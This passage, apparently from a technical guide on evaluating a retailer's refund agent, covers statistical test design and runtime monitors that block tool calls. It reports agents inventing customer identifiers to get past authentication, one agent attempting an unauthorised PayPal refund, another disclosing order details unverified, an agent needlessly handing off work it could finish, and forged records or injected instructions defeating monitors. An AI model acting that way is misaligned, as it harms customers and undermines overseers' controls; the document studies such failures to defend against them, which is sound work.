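These results come mainly from simulated data, and the method assumes that the human labels are correct. It also doesn't make a poor judge much more useful. In the example above, the estimate would typically be off by about 1.6 points, compared with 1.8 if the retailer used only the 400 human verdicts. Li found a similarly small gain with real judges. When people label 80 problems for both versions, adding the judges' verdicts would narrow the confidence interval by only about 5%.

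### A procedure for the refund agent

The retailer should start with everything a program can check, including the final state and the order of the logged steps. These checks take little enough compute to apply to every run. Someone should read a sample of the passes as well as the failures, since a faulty checker can pass a bad run or fail a good one.

An LLM judge can check the requirements that depend on meaning, with one narrow question per call, such as whether the customer's "yes" referred to the refund that the agent then paid, or whether the agent explained its refusal. For each new version of the agent, people should label a random sample of its runs without seeing the judge's verdicts or knowing which version they are reading. Comparing their labels with the judge's verdicts will show whether the judge's errors have changed, provided the sample contains enough failures.

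To compare two versions, the retailer should run both on the same tasks, draw some of those tasks at random, and have people label both versions' runs. Neither version can then look better because it got easier tasks. Labelling 200 tasks this way, with one run per version, costs $4,000. If the judge's scores show an improvement that the labels don't support, the retailer should go by the labels.

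Labelling a few hundred randomly chosen runs will almost never catch severe failures, because they are too rare. To catch them, the retailer needs a program that searches every message for names, addresses and order numbers from other accounts, and a person who reads every run it flags. The program can miss an address that the agent words differently from the record, so the judge should also answer a separate question about disclosure on every run.

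## Deciding how many runs to make

At $0.50 a run, the retailer can afford thousands of sandbox runs. The number it needs depends on whether it wants to estimate the agent's success rate, detect that a new version is worse, or show that a severe failure is rare.

| Question | Runs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| What is the success rate, to within 2 percentage points, if it is near 90%? | About 865 | About $430 |
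| Has the success rate fallen from 90% to 87%? | About 1,770 per version | $885 per version |
| Do severe failures happen less than once in 10,000 requests? | About 30,000, with no severe failure | $15,000 |

These figures assume that every run tests a fresh request drawn at random from those customers send, and that the grader makes no mistakes.

### Estimating a success rate

If an agent succeeds with probability p, the share of successes in n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share, so halving its width takes four times as many runs.

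This simple interval fails near 0% and 100%. After 20 successes in 20 runs, it has no width. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, gives a more careful lower limit of 83.2% for that result.

Suppose the refund agent passes 196 of 200 runs. The Wilson interval, a more reliable formula, puts its true success rate between 95.0% and 99.2%. Its ordinary mistakes could therefore cost from $3,200 to $20,000 a week, and the retailer can't yet tell whether the agent meets the 1% limit.

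In *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing agents after a change, a version passes if the whole interval lies above the required rate and fails if the whole interval lies below it. Otherwise the result is "inconclusive", and the tester has to make more runs or ask a person to decide. With a required rate of 99%, the refund agent's 196 passes are inconclusive. Even if the agent succeeded in 99.5% of runs, it would need about 1,520 runs to pass, at a cost of $760.

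### Detecting a regression

A test for a regression can raise a false alarm about an agent that hasn't changed, or it can miss a real fall. Testers conventionally accept a 5% chance of a false alarm (the *significance level*) and want an 80% chance of catching the fall (the *power*). If the old version succeeds at rate p₁ and the new one at rate p₂, each needs this many runs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

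The 1.96 comes from the significance level and allows for a change in either direction. The 0.84 comes from the power. For a fall from 90% to 87%, n is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1131) / 0.0009, or about 1,770. Bhardwaj tests only for falls, so 1.64 replaces 1.96 and n drops to about 1,395.

A three-point fall would cost the retailer $12,000 a week in extra mistakes, so spending $1,770 to test both versions is cheap. Smaller falls take many more runs to detect. A fall from 90% to 89% would cost $4,000 a week, but detecting it takes about 14,750 runs per version, which would cost $14,750 for both versions.

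How much results vary between runs also depends on the set of tasks. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates how many runs it takes to tell apart two methods for improving agents automatically. Detecting a gap of 3.4 points, the median in nine earlier papers, takes five runs per method on a set of spreadsheet tasks but 23 on a set of command-line tasks. The retailer should therefore measure the variation on its own tasks before deciding how many runs to make.

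It should also decide beforehand which comparisons count. If it tests 20 kinds of refund request separately, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. AgentAssay uses the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires stronger evidence for each comparison when there are many. This lowers statistical power, so each kind of request needs more runs.

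### Repeating a task or writing a new one

The retailer doesn't have 1,770 different tasks. It could run 354 tasks five times each, but repeated runs of the same task are not independent draws from customers' requests. If a task is unusually hard, all five runs are likely to fail.

*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) separates the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks from the variation that comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same task. The *intraclass correlation*, r, is the share that comes from differences between tasks. The three agents described earlier each succeed in 90% of runs, but r is different for each. One has a 90% chance of success on every task, so r is 0 and repeating a task is as informative as running a new one. Another always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, so r is 1 and repeating a task adds no information.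 The third always succeeds on half the tasks and has an 80% chance on the rest, which makes r about 0.11.

With M tasks and k runs of each, the variance of the average success rate is

[p(1 − p)/M] × [r + (1 − r)/k]

More repeats shrink only the second term in the last bracket. The variance is 1 + (k − 1)r times what it would be with the same number of independent runs. With five repeats and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 3, so the retailer's 1,770 runs would give the same precision as 590 independent runs. To reach its planned power, the retailer would need 5,310 runs, five on each of 1,062 tasks. These would cost $2,655 per version.

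Even a small correlation between runs on the same item can substantially increase the number of runs needed. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in an agent's stored notes, used 36 facts with ten runs each. The correlation between runs on the same fact was only 0.077, but it raised the number of runs needed per group from 97 to 164. Repeated ratings by one LLM judge can be much more strongly correlated. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found correlations of 0.50 to 0.93 on one benchmark, so ten ratings of the same item gave less information than two independent ones.

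New tasks are more informative than repeats, but they cost more. Suppose the retailer has 200 tasks, a success rate of 90% and a correlation of 0.5. One run per task gives a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. Five runs per task reduce it to 1.6, and unlimited repeats could not bring it below 1.5. A thousand different tasks, run once each, would reduce it to 0.9. But if a person checks every new task at $10, the extra 800 tasks would cost $8,000, while the 800 repeats cost $400.

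For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when

k = √[(cost of a task / cost of a run) × (1 − r)/r]

At $10 per task and $0.50 per run, this gives four or five runs per task. If the retailer will use the same tasks to test ten versions, the cost of each task falls to $1 per version and the best number of runs falls to one or two.

The factor applies only when the retailer wants to draw conclusions about customers' requests in general. If it only wants to know whether the agent has changed on these particular tasks, their difficulty is fixed and adds no uncertainty. For that narrower question, Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point gain on their 500 coding tasks takes about nine complete rounds per agent, or 4,500 attempts, and that detecting a one-point gain takes 36 rounds. With the least variable results they observed, eight rounds would be enough to detect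 the one-point gain.

### Comparing versions on the same tasks

Differences between tasks make repeats less informative but make testing both versions on the same tasks more useful. If a task is hard for both, its difficulty cancels out of the comparison. If the same tasks are hard for both versions and the correlation is 0.5, the retailer needs about 890 tasks instead of 1,770, with one run per version on each task, at a cost of $445 per version.

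The standard method for such pairs is McNemar's test, which counts only the disagreements, meaning tasks that one version passes and the other fails. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, so the probability that all m disagreements favour the same version is 2 × (1/2)^m. This is 6.3% for five disagreements and 3.1% for six, so at least six are needed to reach the 5% level.

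Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) point out in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* that the smallest gap this test can detect on n tasks is 6/n. On the 48 coding tasks in their main data set, that is 12.5 percentage points. In practice, each agent also solves some tasks that the other fails, so the gap must be 20.7 points for the test to have 80% power. The top agent cost $170.78 to run on those tasks. Another cost $34.16 and scored 14.6 points lower, but the data could not show either that the more expensive agent was better or that the two were equally good.

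Pairing doesn't reduce the number of runs needed if every task is equally hard, and reduces it only a little if the new version fails on different tasks from the old one. Repeats can also be less useful in a paired test. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) applies the same factor to paired differences, using the correlation measured on those differences. If a rewritten refund policy affects only late deliveries, results will change a lot on those tasks and not at all on others. The retailer will then learn less from running the same late deliveries again than from adding new ones.

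### Bounding a rare failure

Severe failures may not appear in the test. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%, which is far too high for disclosures of customers' data. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs and costs $15,000. Showing that it meets the retailer's limit of 1 in 50,000 takes 150,000 clean runs and costs $75,000. If a person had to check each of those 150,000 runs, the bill would be $1.5 million.

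The agent must also be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. If its true rate of severe failures were exactly 1 in 50,000, it would have only a 5% chance of completing 150,000 runs without one. At a tenth of that rate, it would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A single severe failure in 30,000 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300. The retailer would presumably fix the fault, but the count would then have to start again because the earlier runs tested a different version of the agent.

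Repeats can make the bound look much stronger than it is. The retailer could reach 30,000 runs by running 200 tasks 150 times each. But suppose the agent reveals an address whenever a caller claims to be the customer's husband, and none of the 200 tasks includes such a caller. More repeats will never expose the fault. If failures depend entirely on the kind of request, the retailer has 200 independent observations, and the bound is 1.5%. (A grader that misses half of all disclosures would double it again.)

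Random sandbox runs are therefore a poor main source of evidence for a limit of 1 in 50,000. The retailer can afford to use them to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000, which takes 3,000 runs and costs $1,500. For lower rates, it will get more from restrictions enforced in code and from tests of the requests most likely to cause a disclosure.

### Stopping early

Fixing the number of runs in advance can be wasteful. If a new version fails 60 of its first 100 runs, the other 1,670 are unnecessary. But a tester who keeps checking an ordinary confidence interval and stops when the result looks good will often be wrong, as the simulation by Ameur and colleagues showed. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that such an interval is valid only for a number of runs chosen in advance. It recommends a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance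 that they all contain the true rate, so the tester can stop at any time. *CELEUS* (2026) warns that many methods that choose informative cases as they go lack this guarantee.

The classic method for choosing between two rates is Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*. It keeps a running score of how much better the results fit the lower success rate than the higher one. Suppose the retailer knows that the old agent succeeds in 90% of runs and wants to detect a fall to 87%. Each pass adds ln(0.87/0.90), or −0.034, to the score, and each failure adds ln(0.13/0.10), or 0.262. With the same 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power as before, the retailer accepts the new version if the score reaches −1.56, rejects it if the score reaches 2.77, and otherwise makes another run. If the first 46 runs all pass, the retailer can accept the new version.

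On average, this test takes about 310 runs if the agent's rate is unchanged and about 410 if it has fallen to 87%. A fixed test of the same question takes about 670. The average is highest, at about 490, when the true rate lies between the two, and a single test can by chance take much longer than the fixed one. All these numbers are lower than 1,770 partly because the old version's 90% is treated as known. If that figure is an estimate from a few hundred runs, its error also affects the verdict.

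Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test cut the number of runs in AgentAssay from 100 to 22, but the evidence is thin. It comes from ten combinations of four models and three scenarios. The tasks were tiny, with earlier runs in the same scenarios averaging between about 100 and 560 tokens, depending on the model. Every agent passed every run, so the test always stopped after the same number of passes. The experiment therefore shows how quickly the method approves a perfect agent, but not how well it detects a drop in the pass rate, because there was none to detect.

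AgentAssay also compares "fingerprints" of trajectories, which record features such as the tools used, the number of steps and the cost. These comparisons flagged a change in behaviour 86% of the time, but nobody had planted a fault, so we can't tell whether the flags were false alarms. The claimed saving of 100% comes from analysing stored trajectories instead of running the agent. Bhardwaj acknowledges that this method can't detect a regression in a new version, because no trajectories of that version exist. Stored runs of the old version can still save half the cost of a comparison.

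The UK AI Security Institute's tool optstop stops testing when an estimate is precise enough (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). After each batch of results, a statistical model estimates the success rate on each item and on the whole group of items. The tool stops repeating an item, or testing the group, once the 97% interval for the corresponding success rate is narrower than a width the tester sets. Pilditch's main experiment used a width of five percentage points. The tool can also stop when further runs barely narrow the interval.

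Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, most with 200 items and ten repeats of each. The tool would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials. On a scale from 0 to 1, the resulting scores differed from those using all the trials by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. For pass-or-fail scores, the kind the retailer uses, it would have removed 59% to 84% of the trials. However, none of the settings involved agents; they were mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions and writing tasks. In a separate simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

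The saving depends on how many unnecessary runs the original plan included. A plan with ten repeats per item has many, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from leaner designs. A width of five points is also too coarse for detecting a three-point fall. The items must come in random order, or an easy first batch could end the test too soon. The tool has a safeguard against stopping early when the success rate is below 1%, which protects rare successes. The retailer is worried about rare failures, so it would have to score failures as 1 and passes as 0 for the safeguard to cover them.

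Other results on early stopping are more modest. *Physical AI* cites a sequential test for robots that needed up to 32% fewer trials without losing accuracy. Srinivasan and Menzies used 16 percentage points less of the budget by stopping tests once further gains looked small. But the share of acceptable choices between coding agents fell from 76% to 61%. A choice was acceptable if the agent was affordable and the data could not distinguish it from the best.

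They had more success with *successive halving*, which gives every candidate a small budget, drops the weaker half and repeats. On the coding tasks, it made an acceptable choice 80% of the time for 6.6% of the cost of testing all 34 candidates fully. That figure assumes the tester knows the cost of each run in advance, and the advantage was smaller without this knowledge. The method suits a retailer choosing among many agents, but it is of little use for comparing only an old version with a new one.

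### Choosing which cases to run

The retailer can also save money by choosing its cases more carefully. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) gives more runs to cases where a failure is likely and would matter. It scores the impact of a failure from 1 for looking something up to 5 for an irreversible action. For each case, the method draws a failure rate at random from a range of plausible rates and multiplies it by the impact score. It runs the case with the highest result, updates that case's range and repeats. Because the draw is random, the method still sometimes runs cases whose failure rates are very uncertain. A second model predicts failure rates for untried cases from features such as whether they involve a payment.

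In a test that replayed 824 recorded runs of a GPT-4o agent on 70 airline tasks, the method found 86% of the impact-weighted failures that a perfectly informed tester could have found in 50 runs. Spreading the 50 runs evenly found 25% of that maximum. A much simpler rule, which usually picks the case with the highest impact times observed failure rate, found 82%. The method's 86% amounts to only about a fifth of the impact-weighted failures in all the recorded runs.

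The method's advantage shrinks as the budget grows. With 700 runs, it found almost everything, but spreading runs evenly still found 81%. The advantage probably also shrinks as agents improve. The GPT-4o agent failed in about 40% of runs, which gave the method plenty of failures to learn from. If the refund agent fails in 1% of runs, 50 random runs have a 61% chance of containing no failures. The method would still use the impact scores to direct runs towards disclosures and payments, but the retailer could do that with a sorted list.

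*Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, November 2026) compares fourteen ways of selecting tasks before any runs, including random choice, on ten agent benchmarks. The best way to estimate a success rate was usually different from the best way to find failures.

For estimating the rate, Category Partition did best on five of the ten benchmarks. It sorts tasks by features such as type, topic and length, then takes one from each category in turn. On 500 coding tasks, running 100 chosen this way gave a median error of 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random choice. For one agent, running 100 tasks instead of all 500 reduced the cost from $225 to $47. But on the airline tasks from *τ-bench*, the closest to the retailer's work, choosing ten of the 50 tasks this way gave a median error of 13.0 points, compared with 10.8 for random choice. With so few tasks, neither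 estimate was much use.

Having a language model rate the difficulty of each task, then running the hardest first, worked better for finding failures. On the coding tasks, this found a median of 53 failures in 100 tasks, compared with 27 for random choice. Estimating the overall success rate from those tasks gave an error of 25.8 points, because hard tasks are not typical. This method also saved less money, because hard tasks take longer to run. The 100 hardest cost $80, compared with $45 for a random 100. As the selection approaches the full set of tasks, the results of all the methods converge and the savings disappear.

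The retailer should therefore keep two separate sets of runs. It can choose one set to provoke failures and use what it finds to repair the agent. It should draw the other at random from its customers' requests and calculate the success rate from that set alone.

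## Proving properties and enforcing rules while the agent runs

Using random sandbox runs to show that severe failures happen less than once in 50,000 requests is too expensive, so the retailer needs to make some of those failures impossible. To do this, it can analyse the ordinary code around the language model: the tools, the rules that decide which tool calls go through, and the agent's plan, if the agent writes one down before acting. It can't analyse the model itself this way, because the model is too large and accepts any text as input.

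*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) shows that direct analysis of a model still works only in narrow cases. It presents a tool that describes a situation to the model in words, records the action the model picks, and repeats this for each situation that could follow until it has covered every reachable one. The tool can then calculate the exact probability of a failure. But the method requires a model whose choice depends only on the current situation. The refund agent's choices depend on the whole conversation, and customers can write anything.

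### A rule in temporal logic

*Temporal logic* is a formal language for statements about the order of events. The retailer's most important rule is that a refund to a customer must come after a successful identity check for that customer:

□ ∀c. (refund(c) → ◆ verified(c))

Here □ means "at every step", ∀c means "for every customer c", the arrow means "if … then", and ◆ means "at some step up to now". A *monitor* is a program that applies the rule during a run. Before a tool runs, the monitor adds the proposed call to its log and looks for a violation, which is a refund with no earlier verification, written refund(c) ∧ ¬◆ verified(c). If it finds one, it returns an error and the tool doesn't run.

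| Step | Good run | Check skipped | Wrong customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer 17 passes the identity check | Agent looks up customer 17's order | Customer 17 passes the identity check |
| 2 | Agent looks up customer 17's order | Agent proposes a refund to customer 17: **blocked** | Agent looks up customer 71's order |
| 3 | Agent proposes a refund to customer 17: allowed | Customer 17 passes the identity check | Agent proposes a refund to customer 71: **blocked** |
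| 4 | Run ends | Agent proposes the refund again: allowed | Agent hands over to a person |

The formula can include a time limit, so that an identity check counts only if it is less than an hour old. Rules about the future are harder to enforce. If the agent must send a receipt after every refund, no single tool call breaks the rule, so the monitor has no call to block. It can detect a missing receipt only when the run ends.

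### Checking every path

*Model checking* explores every state that a simplified description of a system can reach and tests a rule against all of them. A description of the refund agent might have three states: unverified, verified and paid. To be safe, the description should let the language model propose any tool call at any moment. If the payment tool works only after a successful check, no path leads straight from "unverified" to "paid". If somebody later adds a store-credit tool that doesn't require the check, the model checker finds and reports the new path.

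Every extra detail multiplies the number of states. Dantas and colleagues estimate that existing verified systems can handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, which is enough to process a refund but not to complete a long programming task.

A failure that code can't rule out may still have a known probability. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) sets out the usual procedure for calculating it. An engineer describes the system as a *Markov chain*, a set of states with a fixed probability for each move between them, and writes the limit in PCTL, a temporal logic with probabilities. The retailer's limit might be

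P≤0.001 [F unverified refund]

which means that the probability of an unverified refund at any point in a run is at most 0.1%. Suppose the agent skips the identity check in 2% of runs and a monitor catches 95% of those. Then 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, so 0.1% of runs get through and the system just meets the limit. That is still ten unverified refunds a week. If one in fifty of them went to an impostor who also saw the customer's data, the retailer would have used up its whole allowance of one severe failure in 50,000 requests.

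The calculation is exact, but the two rates are estimates. If testers planted 100 skipped checks and the monitor caught 95, its true detection rate could be between about 89% and 98%, giving between 4 and 22 unverified refunds a week. The result also assumes that the rates stay the same. If a new model skipped the check in 6% of runs, the number of unverified refunds would triple. If a blocked agent tried twice more, with a fresh 5% chance of getting past the monitor each time, 0.29% of runs would get through.

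*ProbGuard* (2025) estimates such a chain by counting how often one state follows another in recorded runs. It collects runs until the estimated probabilities are close enough to the true ones at a chosen level of confidence. The monitor can then warn of a likely violation before it happens. According to Dantas and colleagues, ProbGuard reduced unsafe behaviour in household agents by 65% while the agents completed 80% of their tasks. The method needs runs from the same kind of work, and the retailer would have to collect new ones after each significant change to its agent.

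A monitor that fails to detect 5% of skipped checks probably relies on a language model or statistics. A check coded into the payment tool runs on every payment made through the tool, so the retailer should use one wherever it can state the rule exactly.

### Enforcing rules as the model writes

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks tool calls during generation. Developers write rules such as "before looking up an order, the agent must have found the user by email, and the order must belong to that user". When the model completes a call, Agent-C adds it to the log and passes the log and the rules to a *solver*, a program that determines whether a set of logical statements can all be true. If no continuation of the run could satisfy the rules, Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

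With open-weight models, Agent-C can go back to the start of the tool call and continue from there. Commercial providers don't give outsiders that much control, so Agent-C has to discard the reply and prompt the model again. The forbidden call never reaches the tool in either case. If the model runs out of attempts, it gets an error message.

The researchers tested Agent-C on the 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks of *τ-bench*, plus 34 adversarial tasks in which the customer wants something forbidden. They compared it with unrestricted agents, with AgentSpec, which applies hand-written rules to tool calls, and with DynaGuard, a language model that judges whether an action follows the policy. In one ordinary shop task, an agent monitored by DynaGuard looked up a customer's order and disclosed its details without identifying the customer first. In an adversarial task, an unrestricted Claude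 Sonnet 4.5 tried to send a refund to a PayPal account although the customer had paid by credit card.

Agent-C ended every run without a rule violation. Unrestricted Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke a rule in 7% of the ordinary shop tasks and 30% of the airline tasks. Enforcement also raised the share of tasks that the agent completed without a violation, usually by a modest amount for commercial models and by much more for small open ones. However, it slowed the agent down. With the open model Qwen3-32B, an ordinary task took 480 seconds on average instead of 333, or 44% longer.

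### Verifying a plan before the first action

A monitor checks one call at a time, so by the time it stops an agent, the agent may already have gone wrong. In *SOTERIA*, He, Desai and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by making the agent write a plan first. The plan is a kind of flowchart written in a small programming language, with tool calls as steps and conditions at the branches.

Each tool has a *contract*, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. For the retailer's payment tool, the precondition might be that the refund amount is positive and no more than the customer paid. The postcondition might be that a refund of that amount is now on record.

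An automatic verifier called Dafny then tries to prove that every call in the plan meets its precondition, that the plan can't get stuck, and that every path through it obeys the policy rules. In the paper's example, an airline agent plans to look up a reservation, check that the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and cancel. Dafny rejects this plan because no step checks whether the customer has already flown. The planner gets an explanation and up to eight retries. If no plan is fully verified by then, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.

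The agent can depart from a good plan, so a monitor also checks every call against the same rules. If the agent tries to cancel without checking whether any flights have already been flown, the monitor blocks the call and reports the missing step. The agent then runs the check and cancels. If a tool returns a result that breaks its own postcondition, Soteria stops the run, because the proof assumed the tool would meet its contract.

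He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks from a newer version of the shop and airline benchmark and from Toolathlon, which covers longer jobs with files and documents. The table gives the share of tasks completed without a rule violation.

| System, model and tasks | No enforcement | Best rival guardrail | With the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B, shop | 25.5% | 37.4% | 53.3% |
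| Agent-C, Qwen3-32B, airline | 17.3% | 38.7% | 35.8% |
| Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5, shop | 76.5% | Not tested | 80.5% |
| Soteria, GPT-5.4-mini, airline | 34.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, shop | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6, Toolathlon | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

Soteria's large gain in the shop is measured against a suspiciously low baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 did far worse without enforcement than the older Sonnet 4.5 had done in the Agent-C tests, although the benchmark versions differ and He and colleagues ran their models at low reasoning effort. Without enforcement, Opus often gathered all the facts and then handed the customer to a person instead of making the exchange. Much of the gain may therefore come from giving a hesitant agent a plan that specifies when to act, which is useful but has little to do with proof.

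Most of the results also come from a single run per task. The researchers repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, allowing three planning retries instead of eight. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. AgentSpec still allowed about four violations per round, and Soteria allowed none.

Planning again after every customer message raised the cost of a shop task with Opus from $0.37 to $0.64. If the retailer paid the same extra $0.27 per request, Soteria would pay for itself by preventing one $40 mistake in about 150 requests. On Toolathlon, where the agent plans only once, Soteria more than halved the cost.

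### When blocking leaves the customer without a refund

Enforcement can also stop an agent from finishing its tasks. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two open-weight models on *τ-bench* with a verifier that could reject each action. The verifier intervened in up to 94% of runs, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation. After a block, they went on to succeed at most 21% of the time, and almost never in the harder retail tasks. With the verifier, runs used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Many violations came from agents that invented a customer's identifier to get past authentication.

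The design explains some of this. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, and after three rejected attempts the system let the last proposal through. Agent-C has no such exception. The use of small models can't explain all of it, because Agent-C raised Qwen3-8B's success rate in the shop from 11.3% to 42.1%. But the two studies defined violations differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

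The retailer can avoid the worst of these problems with a few simple changes. The payment tool should take the customer's identity from the record of the successful check, not from a number the model supplies. The error message should name the missing step, and the agent should hand the conversation to a person after a few blocked attempts.

### What "100% conformance" covers

Agent-C and Soteria both report 100% conformance, meaning that no run in their tests broke any of the formal rules. Soteria judges conformance by the same rules that its monitor enforces, so a working monitor should produce a perfect score. The score shows that the monitor works, but gives little evidence about whether the agent followed the whole written policy.

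The monitor is also needed to bring violations to zero. When He and colleagues gave GPT-5.4-mini verified plans for the airline tasks but no monitor, they still counted 10 violations, compared with 13 for unverified plans, because the agent didn't always follow the plan.

Conformance also doesn't mean that the agent did the job. Soteria's agent with Opus conformed in every Toolathlon task but completed fewer than a fifth of them. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a run has obeyed the rules so far, it will still obey them after the next tool call that Agent-C lets through. For rules about what must happen later, their proof covers only runs that end normally. It also assumes that nobody else changes the tools' data between Agent-C's check and the agent's call. If a staff member refunds the headphones in that interval, the customer may get $60 twice.

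The largest gap for the retailer is that these rules apply to tool calls, while its most expensive failure is a message. The payment rule would allow the second run in the table above to reveal customer 17's address after step 1, since the agent had already looked up the order. The remedy is to apply the rule earlier, as Agent-C does:

□ ∀c. (lookup(c) → ◆ verified(c))

If the lookup tool returns nothing about a customer until that customer has passed the check, the model has no address to reveal, unless customer data reaches it by another route, such as notes saved from an earlier conversation. This restriction doesn't stop an impostor who knows the right postcode, because the impostor will pass the check.

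Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for 100% conformance in closed domains as "Very Low", the bottom grade on their scale, partly because it comes from two studies in narrow settings. That grade seems fair for how well the results will apply to other companies' policies, but the argument that a blocked call can't take effect doesn't depend on the number of studies.

### What the log has to record

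A rule about earlier events is useless if nobody recorded them. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues tested this in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (October 2026), using existing recordings without running any agents. The recordings came from AgentDojo, in which attackers hide instructions in emails and other content that an agent reads, and STAC, a set of 483 attacks that each combine harmless-looking tool calls into a harmful sequence. The researchers fed the recordings to MonPoly, an established monitor for temporal logic, with five general rules of the form "a risky action needs an earlier approval".

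The rules flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks and 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks on a GPT-4o agent. They also flagged 29.3% of 123 harmless runs. If the retailer's monitor flagged harmless runs at that rate and a person reviewed every alarm, the reviews would cost about $29,000 a week.

The problem was the AgentDojo recordings rather than the logic. They contain no approvals, because the user gives one instruction and then says nothing more. The condition "no earlier approval" was therefore always true, and the rules did no better than a list of risky words would have. The recordings also had no timestamps. The researchers concluded that monitoring adds value only when the log contains a history that the monitor can trust. In *τ-bench*, where a customer takes part throughout, they found explicit permission before the change in 52.5% of 1,980 recorded conversations.

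Where the recordings did contain useful facts, narrower rules worked better. One rule flagged a bank transfer only if the recipient had never appeared in earlier account data. This cut false alarms on harmless banking runs from 44% to 24%, while detection fell from 79% to 70%. But such facts can be forged. When the researchers added one line that looked like an account record and named the attacker, the rule missed 94% of the transfers it had flagged before. They fixed this by trusting a name only if it was in the reply to a lookup the agent had made. None of the forged lines worked after that, and detection and false alarm rates stayed the same.

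The study can't show how an agent would respond to being blocked, and the fix covers only the forgeries the researchers tried. But the retailer can act on the study's main finding at little cost. Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the recipient, the source of the information, an approval number, and the state of the records before and after. The customer's "yes" should have an approval number tied to the order and the amount, so that a "yes" to $60 can't authorise $600.

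### Checking the rules themselves

With formal enforcement, the retailer no longer has to trust the agent, but it has to trust the log, a list of assumptions and the translation of its policy into logic. A monitor with the wrong rule is arguably worse than none, because it gives false confidence.

Language models often do the translating, and they can produce formulas that are grammatical but wrong, which a syntax checker won't catch. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal planning language. Of its translations, 96.1% had valid syntax, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The retailer shouldn't expect three-quarters of its rules to be wrong, because GPT-4o is an old model and a planning problem is much longer than a refund rule.

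In a more recent and encouraging result, Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules for the shop from its policy document. With Qwen3-8B as the agent, these rules gave the same conformance and task success as the hand-written ones, although they included some unnecessary checks. The test covered only one policy and one agent, and the two sets of rules could still differ in cases that the tasks never reach.

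For Soteria, a language model drafted the rules and people compared them with the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each set of tasks, and the finished sets had 24 to 41 rules each. Even so, He and colleagues found wrong and missing rules while auditing their results, and corrected them. This supports both sides of the argument, because people overlooked errors but the rules were few enough to reread in full. Nobody could read every conversation the agent might have.

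Software can do part of the checking. *NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into rules that it verifies before use, and at runtime it accepts facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's own claims. It also describes earlier systems that rewrite the generated code until it passes tests, or that check the rules with a theorem prover. A theorem prover can show that two rules contradict each other, but not whether the rules match what the retailer's managers meant.

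Examples with known verdicts are better at exposing a misunderstanding. Suppose a language model translates the refund rule as □ (refund → ◆ verified), leaving out the customer. This version gives the right verdict on the good run and the run with the skipped check, but the wrong one on the third run, where customer 17 passes the check and customer 71 gets the money. The retailer should write at least one run that each rule must allow and several that it must block, including one with two customers. It should also count how often each rule applies to real conversations, because if a developer renames the payment tool and the formula still contains the old name, the monitor will miss every unchecked refund.

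## Testing the testing tools

Runs with known verdicts can reveal errors in a monitor's rule and in the rest of the retailer's test software. Suppose a tool runs each new version of the refund agent on 200 sandbox cases and raises an alarm if the results look worse than before. If there is no alarm, either the version is sound or the tool has missed a fault. To learn how often the tool misses faults, the retailer has to try the tool on versions it already knows are faulty.

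### Seeded faults and sound twins

A *seeded fault* is a defect deliberately put into the agent. An engineer might delete the sentence about identity checks from the instructions, or rewrite the policy so that the thirty days run from the order instead of the delivery. Each faulty version needs a *sound twin* with a similar but harmless change, such as a rewording of the same sentence. A tool that raised an alarm at every change would catch all the seeded faults, and only its false alarms on the twins would reveal the problem.

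Suppose the engineers make 100 versions of each kind, and the tool flags 80 of the faulty ones and 10 of the sound ones. Its detection rate, d, is 80% and its false alarm rate, f, is 10%. How far the retailer can trust an alarm also depends on s, the share of real new versions that are faulty:

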